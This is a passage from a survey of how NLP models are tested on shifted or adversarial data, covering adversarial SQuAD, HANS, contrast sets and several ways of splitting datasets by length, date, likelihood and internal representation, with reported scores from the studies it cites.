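3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
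4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.
5. The program adds an approved sentence to the end of the passage.

Another passage in the paper is about Super Bowl quarterbacks, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, it answered "Jeff Dean".

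A model fails on adversarial SQuAD if it treats two sentences with different meanings as the same. Adversarial examples in image recognition usually test for the opposite weakness. They add noise too faint for a person to notice, and a model fails if it treats the altered image as different from the original.

Jia and Liang built several versions of the test, which need different amounts of access to the model. They developed these versions on four models, whose average F1 on the unaltered questions was about 76.

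| Version | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Whichever approved sentence (of up to five) gives the worst answer | Its answer to each version | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words, grammatical or not, from the question and a list of common words | Its probabilities for all possible answers, over many trials | 6.7 |
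| AddCommon | Ten words from the list of common words only | The same as AddAny | 46.1 |

AddAny starts with ten random words and changes them one at a time, each time keeping the word that lowers the model's expected F1 most. The resulting gibberish is largely specific to the model under attack. Word sequences that cut one BiDAF model to 4.8 F1 left the other three models between 46 and 61. AddSent's sentences carried over much better. Those chosen to mislead one model still held the others to between 32 and 40, so AddSent is better evidence of a weakness that the models share. AddCommon doesn't take words from the question, yet scores still fell by about 30 points, so some of the damage from AddAny must have a cause other than matching words with the question.

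Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on 12 more published models that they had not used while designing it. Across all 16 models, AddSent lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, and AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6.

### Why people have to take the test too

Jia and Liang gave the same passages to crowdworkers, because the models' drops would mean little if the added sentences made the questions unanswerable or gave a reasonable alternative answer. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Human F1 fell by 3.4 points, from 92.6 on the original passages to 89.2 on AddOneSent, while the models' F1 fell by 28.8 points.

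On AddSent, human F1 fell further, to 79.5, but most of this comes from the scoring. For a passage *p*, question *q* and correct answer *a*, AddSent counts only the worst result over the approved sentences *s*:

score = min over *s* of F1(answer to *q* given *p* + *s*, *a*)

Someone who makes a careless mistake on 5% of questions has a 23% chance of making at least one in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵), even if the added sentences have no effect. AddOneSent allows only one attempt per question, so it compares people and models more fairly.

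Models and people also made different kinds of errors. When one of the four main models got a question right at first but wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer. In that case, the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", which barely altered the meaning.

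The models also failed more often when the added sentence resembled the question more closely, as a model that matches words would. Changing one word leaves most of a long question intact, but can make a sentence based on a short question irrelevant. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which the BiDAF ensemble stayed correct and 11.8% of those in which it failed.

### Training on the misleading sentences

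Jia and Liang tried to make BiDAF more robust by training it on passages with misleading sentences, leaving out the crowdworkers' corrections to save money. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then created a variant, AddSentMod, by moving the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and using a new list of false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2 on AddSentMod, compared with 34.3 for BiDAF without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers on the original list.

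Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues with a method called AddSentDiverse. It inserts the sentence at a random position and draws each false answer from the correct answers to other SQuAD questions, matched by type. Using a stronger version of BiDAF, they compared three sets of training data, two of which had an added sentence in a fifth of their examples.

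| Training data | Unaltered SQuAD | AddSent (at the end) | At the beginning | At a random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more important cue. The model trained on AddSent lost almost 28 points when the sentence moved from the end to the beginning, and only five more when the false answers changed too. In a separate experiment, Wang and Bansal varied the position but kept the fixed list of false answers, and the model scored 73.7 on AddSentMod, only 3.4 points lower than with varied answers.

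Training on AddSentDiverse clearly helped, but every test in the table uses misleading sentences made by altering the question with much the same rules. The scores don't show how the model would handle other kinds of misleading sentences.

A model can also learn the original shortcut in reverse. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) altered multiple-choice exam questions from the RACE dataset and combined each altered question with one of the wrong options to form a sentence. They inserted two such sentences at random positions in the passage. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 62.3% on this test after ordinary training and 88.0% after training on similar examples. The second score is suspicious because the same model scored only 82.1% on unaltered RACE questions.

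Si and colleagues then inserted the original question and the *correct* option into the passage, which should make the answer obvious. The ordinary model scored 95.8%. The model trained on misleading sentences scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had apparently learned that an option is wrong if it appears in a sentence resembling the question. Varying the position of the added sentences in training could not prevent this, because they always contained a wrong option. RACE may be especially prone to the problem, since its correct answers seldom appear word for word in the passage. In SQuAD they always do, often in a sentence much like the question, so a model that rejected every such sentence would get many ordinary questions wrong.

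### HANS: three rules for inference

Jia and Liang altered existing test examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues wrote new ones for HANS from templates so that they could control what each example contained. HANS targets three rules that a model might use to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Each rule covers a narrower set of cases than the one above it in the table.

| Rule: predict that the hypothesis follows if it is... | The rule is right | The rule is wrong |
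|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" → "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

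The constituent rule covers fewer MNLI training examples than the other two, but it is about as accurate as the subsequence rule. It is correct for 1,004 examples and wrong for 58.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the rule is right and five in which it is wrong. One template has the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]", with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. Almost any noun in their vocabulary could plausibly be the subject or object of any verb, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern that a template requires, which makes it unlikely that a model would fail because a verb was unfamiliar.

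Half the examples in HANS are labelled "entailment" and half "non-entailment". A model that always follows the rules gets 100% on the entailment examples and 0% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as a model that guesses, so the two halves need separate scores. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four scored between 93% and 100% on the entailment examples for each rule. The table shows their scores on the non-entailment examples.

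| Model | How it represents a sentence | MNLI test | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Words without their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | A sequence of words | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | A grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Pretrained on large amounts of text | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

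BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on half the examples with a premise like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and a hypothesis like "The senators ran". It was never right when the hypothesis was the other clause, as in "The professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't follow from the premise either.

People found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers scored about the same when the hypothesis follows (75%) as when it doesn't (77%), so their errors don't seem to come from following the three rules. The crowdworkers' scores leave out 105 of the original 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions.

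McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors mostly to its training data. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on examples that swap them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI's 392,702, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI.

To see whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, the researchers left six of the thirty out of training at a time and tested it on those. Accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped rose from 0% to 100%, even though BERT had seen none in training. But on passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Like the RoBERTa model that rejected correct options, BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It had probably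 learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, because the added training data still contained passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow.

### Small edits that change the answer

Adversarial SQuAD and HANS each target shortcuts that the researchers had already identified, while contrast sets are broader. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that a dataset's creators slightly edit some of its test examples, usually in ways that change the correct answer. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks. If an editor replaces it with "with great urgency", the new phrase describes how people demanded the talks, so a parser (a program that identifies grammatical structure) should attach it to "demanded" instead of "talks".

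Because the rest of the text stays the same, most superficial cues in the original example remain but now point to the wrong answer. The editors don't look at a model's answers while they work, so that the examples reflect the task rather than one model's weaknesses. For many datasets, one person can produce 1,000 edited examples in about a week.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and model scores fell on all of them. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and counting over a paragraph, F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers also answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

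They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This can show whether a model noticed the edit. BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original film reviews from the IMDb dataset and 84.2% accurate on edited reviews with the opposite sentiment, and its consistency was 77.8%. If its accuracy on the original versions of the edited reviews was also about 93.8%, the two error rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error. That would mean BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong, so in nearly every failed pair it gave both reviews the same label.

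### Old failures and newer models

Jia and Liang tested models that predate large-scale pretraining. In 2021 researchers were still citing these results as evidence about current systems, which Bowman (2021) criticises in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Newer models already scored much higher, according to results Bowman took from a 2020 paper. The table compares their scores with those of the crowdworkers in the original study.

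| Year | Who answered | AddOneSent | AddSent | Unaltered SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ReasoNet ensemble | 50 | 39 | 81 |
| 2018 | BERT-Base | 72 | 64 | 87 |
| 2019 | XLNet-Base | 77 | 69 | 89 |
| 2017 | Crowdworkers | 89.2 | 79.5 | 92.6 |

Error on AddSent, measured as the distance from a score of 100, fell from 61 to 31 in two years. The weakness remained, since XLNet-Base still lost 12 points on AddOneSent, compared with 3.4 for people. But a writer who cited the 2017 scores as current would have reported about twice the actual error.

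Bowman found the same lag in other research on model failures. In a sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Some delay is reasonable because careful analysis takes time, but readers may combine the newest models' successes with older models' failures and mistakenly conclude that the successes are illusory. Bowman argues that such underclaiming damages researchers' credibility when they warn about real harms and leaves people less prepared for more capable systems.

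Bowman recommends that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was built to trick that model or one like it. The last point matters because if people write questions until a given model gets them wrong, that model scores zero on the resulting test set, however good it is. AddSent is a milder case, since it makes up to five attempts and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

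Results for newer models on adversarial SQuAD are hard to interpret. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, describes their scores on adversarial question answering as "substantially lower" than on ordinary SQuAD. However, this conclusion is based on both adversarial SQuAD and a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a model, and the report gives no separate figure for either. The models' scores showed no such drop on PAWS, an adversarial test in which they judge whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing.

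More elaborate distractions also affected GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) uses questions that require several facts and adds paragraphs that lead through a plausible chain of facts to a wrong answer. In a test on 250 questions, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

Scores on HANS depend heavily on the model. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several large language models on 3,000 examples for each rule, with instructions but no worked examples. Each cell below shows accuracy where the rule is right, then accuracy where it is wrong.

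| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |

GPT-4 shows no sign of using the overlap rule here, though it still leans towards "entailment" on the subsequence and constituent examples. LLaMA2-Chat-13B answers almost exactly as the subsequence and constituent rules predict. Mistral-7B scores 96.2% where the overlap rule is wrong, but it also rejects nearly half of the hypotheses that do follow from their premises, so it may just be less likely to answer "entailment" in general.

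The prompt also affects accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 94.0% on test cases where the constituent rule gives the wrong answer, but fell to 61.3% on those where the subsequence rule does. Adding three MNLI examples to LLaMA2-Chat-70B's prompt lowered its accuracy on cases where the rules are wrong from between 35% and 54% to below 4%. The MNLI examples may have pushed the model towards always answering that the hypothesis follows, since it then got nearly every case right where the hypothesis does follow.

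These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. Researchers also still use HANS to test much older models. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-Base scores 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on examples where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, though results varied widely between training runs. *UNMASK* raises the second figure to 54.3% by searching for shortcuts and training the model to discount them. BERT is convenient for testing such methods because it has the problem they are meant to fix. By Bowman's standard, though, its 9.5% score should not be taken as evidence about current models, since BERT dates from 2018.

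### What a failure and a pass show

A low score is good evidence of a shortcut when the model makes errors that the shortcut predicts and that people don't make. Adversarial SQuAD meets this standard well, since nearly all the models' new errors came from the added sentence. The evidence from HANS is slightly weaker. Every hypothesis in it repeats words from the premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence would get the same scores as one that followed the overlap rule. Template pairs with few words in common would separate the two explanations. McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the rules.

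A model that fails such a test completely may still lose little accuracy on ordinary data. Only 261 of the 392,702 examples in the MNLI training set contradict the overlap rule, so a model that got every example of that kind wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point on data with the same mix. The loss would be much larger in an application where word order often decides the answer, such as checking who owes money to whom in a contract.

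A pass supports a much narrower conclusion than a failure. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets, like adversarial examples and other tests of this kind, have only "negative predictive power". These tests can show that a model's decisions are wrong near the examples tested, but nobody can write every variation that might expose an error. A model could get full marks on HANS and still treat any negation in the premise as a sign of contradiction, because HANS doesn't test for that.

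A model that passes such a test may still be using the shortcut the test targets, particularly if it has trained on similar examples. After such training, BiDAF reached 70.4 on AddSent largely by ignoring the last sentence, and RoBERTa reached 88.0% on its version by rejecting whatever the added sentences said. Researchers discovered these problems only when they changed something that had stayed constant throughout the extra training. For BiDAF, they changed where the added sentence appeared, and for RoBERTa, whether its answer was false.

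## Splitting an existing dataset by a property

Researchers can create an OOD test from an existing dataset by splitting it by a property. For example, they might train on sentences of up to 20 words and test on longer ones. This requires no new writing or annotation, whereas to build adversarial SQuAD and HANS, researchers had to produce new examples and know in advance which shortcut they were looking for. The same annotators labelled both parts of the split dataset under the same instructions, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between separate datasets.

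### Standard splits and random splits

Many older datasets have a standard split, a fixed division into training and test data that all researchers use. Part-of-speech taggers, for example, label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers traditionally train English taggers on sections 0 to 18 of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles and test them on sections 22 to 24. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether the ranking of taggers on this split holds on other divisions of the same articles. They ran six taggers published between 2000 and 2018 and reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, where every difference between two taggers was statistically significant.

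Gorman and Bedrick then made 20 random splits and retrained the taggers on each. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, did not. Stanford had scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and worse on two. On a re-annotated subset of the articles, it was worse on 14 of 20. They concluded that Stanford's lead was overfitted to the standard split and recommended comparing systems on several random splits. Szymański and Gorman (2020) followed up with a Bayesian method that estimates how likely one model is to outperform another, using cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set.

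Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits, probably because splitting by sentence puts parts of the same document in both the training and test sets. For example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document but only once in the standard test set. A random split would spread those 15 occurrences across both sets. Repeated random splits help to show whether a small lead is due to chance, but each one is an easier test than the standard split.

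### Long sentences, distant examples and new text

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argues that random splits overestimate how well a system will do on new text. On seven tasks, it compares random splits with two harder kinds of split and with new samples of similar text.

Their length split puts roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, so every test sentence is longer than any training sentence. Their other split tries to maximise the Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For distributions P and Q,

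W(P, Q) = min over γ of E[d(x, y)],

where d(x, y) is the distance between two examples and γ is a way of matching examples x from P with examples y from Q. Suppose one set has sentences of 5 and 7 words, the other has sentences of 15 and 17, and d is the difference in length. Each sentence must then move 10 words on average, so W is 10.

Finding the split with the largest distance is computationally infeasible for a dataset of realistic size. Søgaard and colleagues instead picked one example at random, put its nearest neighbours in the test set and trained on the rest. They did this five times and averaged the scores. The procedure removes a compact region from the training data, but it only loosely approximates the split with the largest distance, because the random starting point may lie in the middle of the data.

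The new samples were texts that a user would expect the system to handle. For example, the taggers were trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on text from the Xinhua news agency, and a model that predicts emojis was tested on tweets from the day after its training data ended.

Most scores in the table are error reductions, (p − b) / (1 − b), where p is the system's score and b is the score of a simple baseline. In swapped-word detection, a classifier uses BERT's representation of a sentence to decide whether two neighbouring words have changed places. If the baseline guesses right half the time, an error reduction of 0.808 means about 90% accuracy, and 0.450 means about 73%.

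| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Wasserstein split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Swapped-word detection | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word identification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
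| Translation quality estimation (an error, so higher is worse) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

On all seven tasks, the random split gave a better result than the new samples. The length split did so on five tasks and the Wasserstein split on four. The mean squared difference from the new-sample result was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for Wasserstein splits. Random splits could also lead to choosing the wrong system. Removing the tagger's final layer lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on Xinhua text.

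The new samples also differ from the training data in ways that nobody controlled. For tagging, the difference was small. A simple classifier could tell the *Wall Street Journal* development section from the Xinhua text 69% of the time, and from the standard test section 64% of the time. For swapped words, the new sentences came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright, and the older prose may account for part of the fall to 0.450.

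Splitting by a property doesn't always make the test harder. Long texts were easier than average in emoji prediction and news classification, perhaps because they contain more clues. When scores do fall on long sentences, the model may have failed to carry over what it learned from short ones, or long sentences may be harder for any model. Søgaard and colleagues also held out lengths chosen at random, and swapped-word detection scored 0.798, about the same as on the standard split (0.800). An unfamiliar length therefore does not lower scores by itself, but this result fits both explanations for the lower scores on the longest sentences. To separate them, a researcher could train a second model on sentences of all lengths and test it on the same long ones.

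Another problem with a Wasserstein split is that a compact region of the data may contain an unusual mix of labels. To prevent this, Wecker, Friedrich and Adel (2020), in *CLUSTERDATASPLIT*, grouped film-review phrases with similar vocabulary into five clusters with equal sizes and equal proportions of positive and negative labels. They then tested BERT on each cluster after training it on the other four. Its average F1 was 93.2, compared with 94.9 for random groups. The lowest score, 89.8, came from a cluster with many short phrases that are difficult for people too.

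### Splits by date

Splitting by date has a practical purpose, because developers use trained models on text written after the training data. Søgaard and colleagues isolated the effect of time by testing three headline generators on the same articles from late 2004. They used ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a generated headline shares with the real one. A model trained on articles from 1999 to 2003 scored 0.208, and one trained on about as many articles from 1994 to 1998 scored 0.161. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110, so the model with older data had only about half the other model's advantage over copying. Part of this gap was trivial, because newspapers had been switching from "U.S." to "US" and the model with older data wrote "US" less often.

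In financial news, most of a model's apparent skill can come from splitting the data at random. Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, trained models to predict from an article whether a company's stock would rise or fall over the next trading day. They trained on articles from before April 2025 and tested on articles from June 2025 onwards, then repeated this with random splits of the same sizes. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A model that used the text and other data about each article scored 0.076 on random splits and 0.012 on the split by date.

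The ratio between those scores, about 6.5, was the largest in the main comparison, but such ratios are unstable when the lower score is close to zero. On another collection of articles, Xue and colleagues got a ratio of 28.9 because the score on later articles was only 0.001. They consider the difference between the scores more informative. After fine-tuning, FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial text, scored 0.064 on the split by date and 0.048 higher on random splits.

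Much of this gap may have causes other than a shortcut in the wording. A random split puts near-duplicate articles in both the training and test sets, along with articles whose stock returns cover overlapping days. A model can therefore use what it has learned about a particular week's market, which it couldn't do if it had to predict the future. Splitting by date removes most of this leakage but also introduces real changes in the news and the market, so the gap combines the two effects.

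Testing on later text doesn't always lower scores. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) compares models that classify newspaper articles for research on economic policy uncertainty, using a random test set from 1900 to 2012 and a later one from 2006 to 2012. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 77.5 on the random set and 77.2 on the later one, while Longformer, a model for long documents, scored 76.7 and 77.1. The two sets contain different articles, so if the later ones were easier to classify, they could have hidden a small drop in performance.

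Dates are useful even when researchers don't control the training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) treats a language model's scores on texts from successive dates as a time series. The latest score predicted future performance better than the average of the scores from all dates, which is what most benchmarks use.

### Holding out improbable text

Length and date are single properties that a researcher has to choose. Language models offer a broader measure, because the probability that a model assigns to a sentence depends on its vocabulary, grammar and subject all at once. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, put the least probable examples in the test set and trained on the rest. Their scores came from GPT-2, which assigns a sentence of words w₁ to wₙ the log-likelihood

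log p(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset. To avoid scoring text that the model had been fine-tuned on, they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy fine-tuned on the other two. For natural language inference, they used the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and the label, so a hypothesis could be improbable because it was an odd thing to say about that premise.

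| Dataset | Task | Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, likelihood split | Relative rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Turning questions into database queries | T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 59% |
| SNLI | NLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 93% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 33% |

Accuracy fell further on Spider than on SNLI, but SNLI has the largest relative rise in error because its error started at only 9%. The drop on Spider is about as large as the drop from a split designed to hold out combinations of query parts, on which T5-base scored 66.2.

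Every extra word lowers a sentence's likelihood, so these test sets contain more long sentences. Godbole and Jia controlled for this by grouping examples of similar length and holding out the least likely ones in each group. On Spider, accuracy rose from 66.0 to 71.3, which suggests that length caused over a third of the original drop. On SNLI, accuracy fell slightly further, from 82.6 to 81.6, so length did not explain the drop there. The held-out SNLI hypotheses contain more rare words, and the models' errors included sentences that require knowing what crowd-surfing or Lincoln Logs are.

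Some improbable sentences are harder for people too. Estimated human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, a drop of 5.1 points, compared with 8.4 for ELECTRA-large. When Godbole and Jia reversed the split, training on improbable examples and testing on probable ones, ELECTRA-large reached 96.7%, well above its score on random splits. They take this as evidence that the challenge is generalising to rare examples, since not every shift in likelihood lowers accuracy. But the same pattern would appear if probable examples were easier for both people and models, so the human scores are a better guide to how much of the drop is specific to models.

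The Spider dataset rates each query from easy to extra hard, which allows a more direct measurement of the effect of difficulty. On the development data from a version of the split that used GPT-2 without fine-tuning, T5-base scored 64.8%, compared with 80.6% on a random split. If it had kept its random-split accuracy within each difficulty level, the larger share of hard queries would have lowered its score only to 77.2%, so most of the drop must have another cause.

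Likelihood splits also weaken at least one known shortcut. A RoBERTa model that sees only the hypothesis, and so can't compare it with the premise, scored 70.2% on random splits of SNLI and 64.6% on the likelihood split. This is still far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so a model could get many of the held-out examples right by using cues in the hypothesis alone.

*MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, uses a related property to test language models whose training data its designers didn't choose. It puts questions on less common topics in the test set instead of dividing them at random. Average exact match across models was 24 on the development questions and 21 on the test questions. This shows that the rarer topics are harder, but a model may lack those facts, so the gap is weak evidence about shortcuts.

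### Holding out regions of a model's internal representation

A model's weaknesses may not follow any property that a person would think of. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) therefore splits data according to how a model represents it, using hate speech detection as a test case. Closest-Split is the harder of its two methods.

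1. Fine-tune a language model on the task and record its final-layer representation of each post, often compressed to a few dozen numbers.
2. Group the posts into clusters with similar representations.
3. Put the cluster farthest from all the others in the test set, then add its nearest neighbours until the test set holds 10% of the data. The training and test sets must have the same proportion of each label.
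4. Train a new model on the remaining posts and test it on the held-out region.

On Reddit posts, four models scored an F1 of about 82 for the hate class with random splits, but mostly between 0 and 25 with Closest-Split. On HateXplain, a three-label dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, F1 averaged over the labels fell by around 36 points, to chance level or below.

To check whether the remaining training data was too poor to teach the task, Züfle and colleagues also tested the HateXplain models on posts that they had set aside at random beforehand. The models did about as well on these posts as models trained on random splits. The held-out regions were also hard for models other than the one used to find them, though slightly less so.

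For the splits to be this difficult, the clusters seem to need to come from representations that the model has adapted to the task. Züfle and colleagues found that representations from before fine-tuning did not produce comparably difficult splits. Larson and Shah (2026) used general-purpose sentence representations in *Splytters*, a software library with 31 ways of splitting data. Holding out whole clusters lowered a simple classifier's performance by only 4.5 to 13.4 points on five text classification tasks. This is only weak support for the same explanation, because the two studies also used different tasks and classifiers.

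To find out what made the held-out posts difficult, Züfle and colleagues compared the size of the drop with surface properties of each split. On HateXplain, the strongest correlation was −0.51, with the share of words that the training and test sets had in common. On Reddit, the same correlation was weak and not significant. The only significant correlation there was 0.47, with the number of hate-keyword categories under-represented in training, which had a weaker correlation of 0.32 on HateXplain. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a developer would learn that the detector has a serious blind spot but not what kind of post to collect.

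The method may also select posts that are hard for anyone to classify. Fine-tuning pushes posts with different labels apart, so if a compact region has an ordinary mix of labels, the model probably couldn't separate them there. In a RoBERTa split that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test posts lie between the hateful and the harmless ones. Some may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Good scores on the randomly chosen posts don't rule this out, because those posts come from the whole dataset. A better check would be to train on a random sample that covers the held-out region and test on other posts from the same region.

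### Training only on what a shortcut solves

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, included a control of this kind in a method aimed directly at shortcuts. They divide a dataset into examples that a shortcut probably solves and counterexamples on which it probably fails. They then remove the counterexamples from the training set and test only on counterexamples, which makes the shortcut more reliable in training and useless in the test. Nobody has to name the shortcut, because a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, finds the counterexamples in one of three ways:

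- Fine-tune the model and record the probability it gives to each correct label after every pass through the data. The examples with the lowest averages are the counterexamples.
- Do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis in NLI.
- Cluster the examples by their internal representations. An example is a counterexample if it has a minority label in its cluster, such as a "contradiction" among many cases of "entailment".

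The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI. Each row uses the same test examples throughout.

| Test examples | Trained on all data | Trained on a random 79% | Trained without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Low probability for the correct label | 59.9 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Hypothesis-only model fails | 79.7 | 79.7 | 68.2 |
| Minority label in its cluster | 71.9 | 71.9 | 50.5 |

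Even with all the training data, the model scores 18.5 points lower on the minority examples than on ordinary ones. Shortcuts could explain that gap, but so could difficult or mislabelled test examples. The further drop from 71.9 to 50.5 can't come from the difficulty of the test examples, because both scores are on the same examples. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because the model that scored 71.9 was trained on a random subset of the same size.

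HANS provides an independent check that the clusters capture a real shortcut, because it tests for reliance on word overlap and the clustering method used no information about word overlap. RoBERTa-large trained on all of MNLI was right on 56.5% of the HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow. When it was trained without the minority examples, that fell to 2.9%, while it still got 99.8% of the entailment examples right. The minority examples had kept the model from relying on word overlap.

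Putting back 20% of the counterexamples recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but with 70% put back, the model still scored lower than it did with the full data. Two standard methods for reducing shortcut use helped very little. On MNLI, one raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7% and the other raised it to 51.4%.

These scores reflect what a model learns when its training data contain almost no counterexamples to a shortcut. A model trained on the original dataset has those counterexamples and may rely on the shortcut much less, so the drop from 71.9 to 50.5 doesn't measure that model's reliance on it. The method is better suited to comparing training procedures, since a model trained with a procedure that reduces reliance on strong shortcuts should lose less accuracy.

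### Matching the split to the question

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that no kind of split is right for every purpose. Repeated random splits are suited to checking whether one system's small lead over another is real, as Gorman and Bedrick did. If developers know how future inputs will differ, they should split by that property. A company that retrains its classifier once a year should test it on the following year's text, and one whose users write long documents should hold out long documents. Developers can then see from a drop in performance which inputs to worry about, though they still need the control for difficulty.

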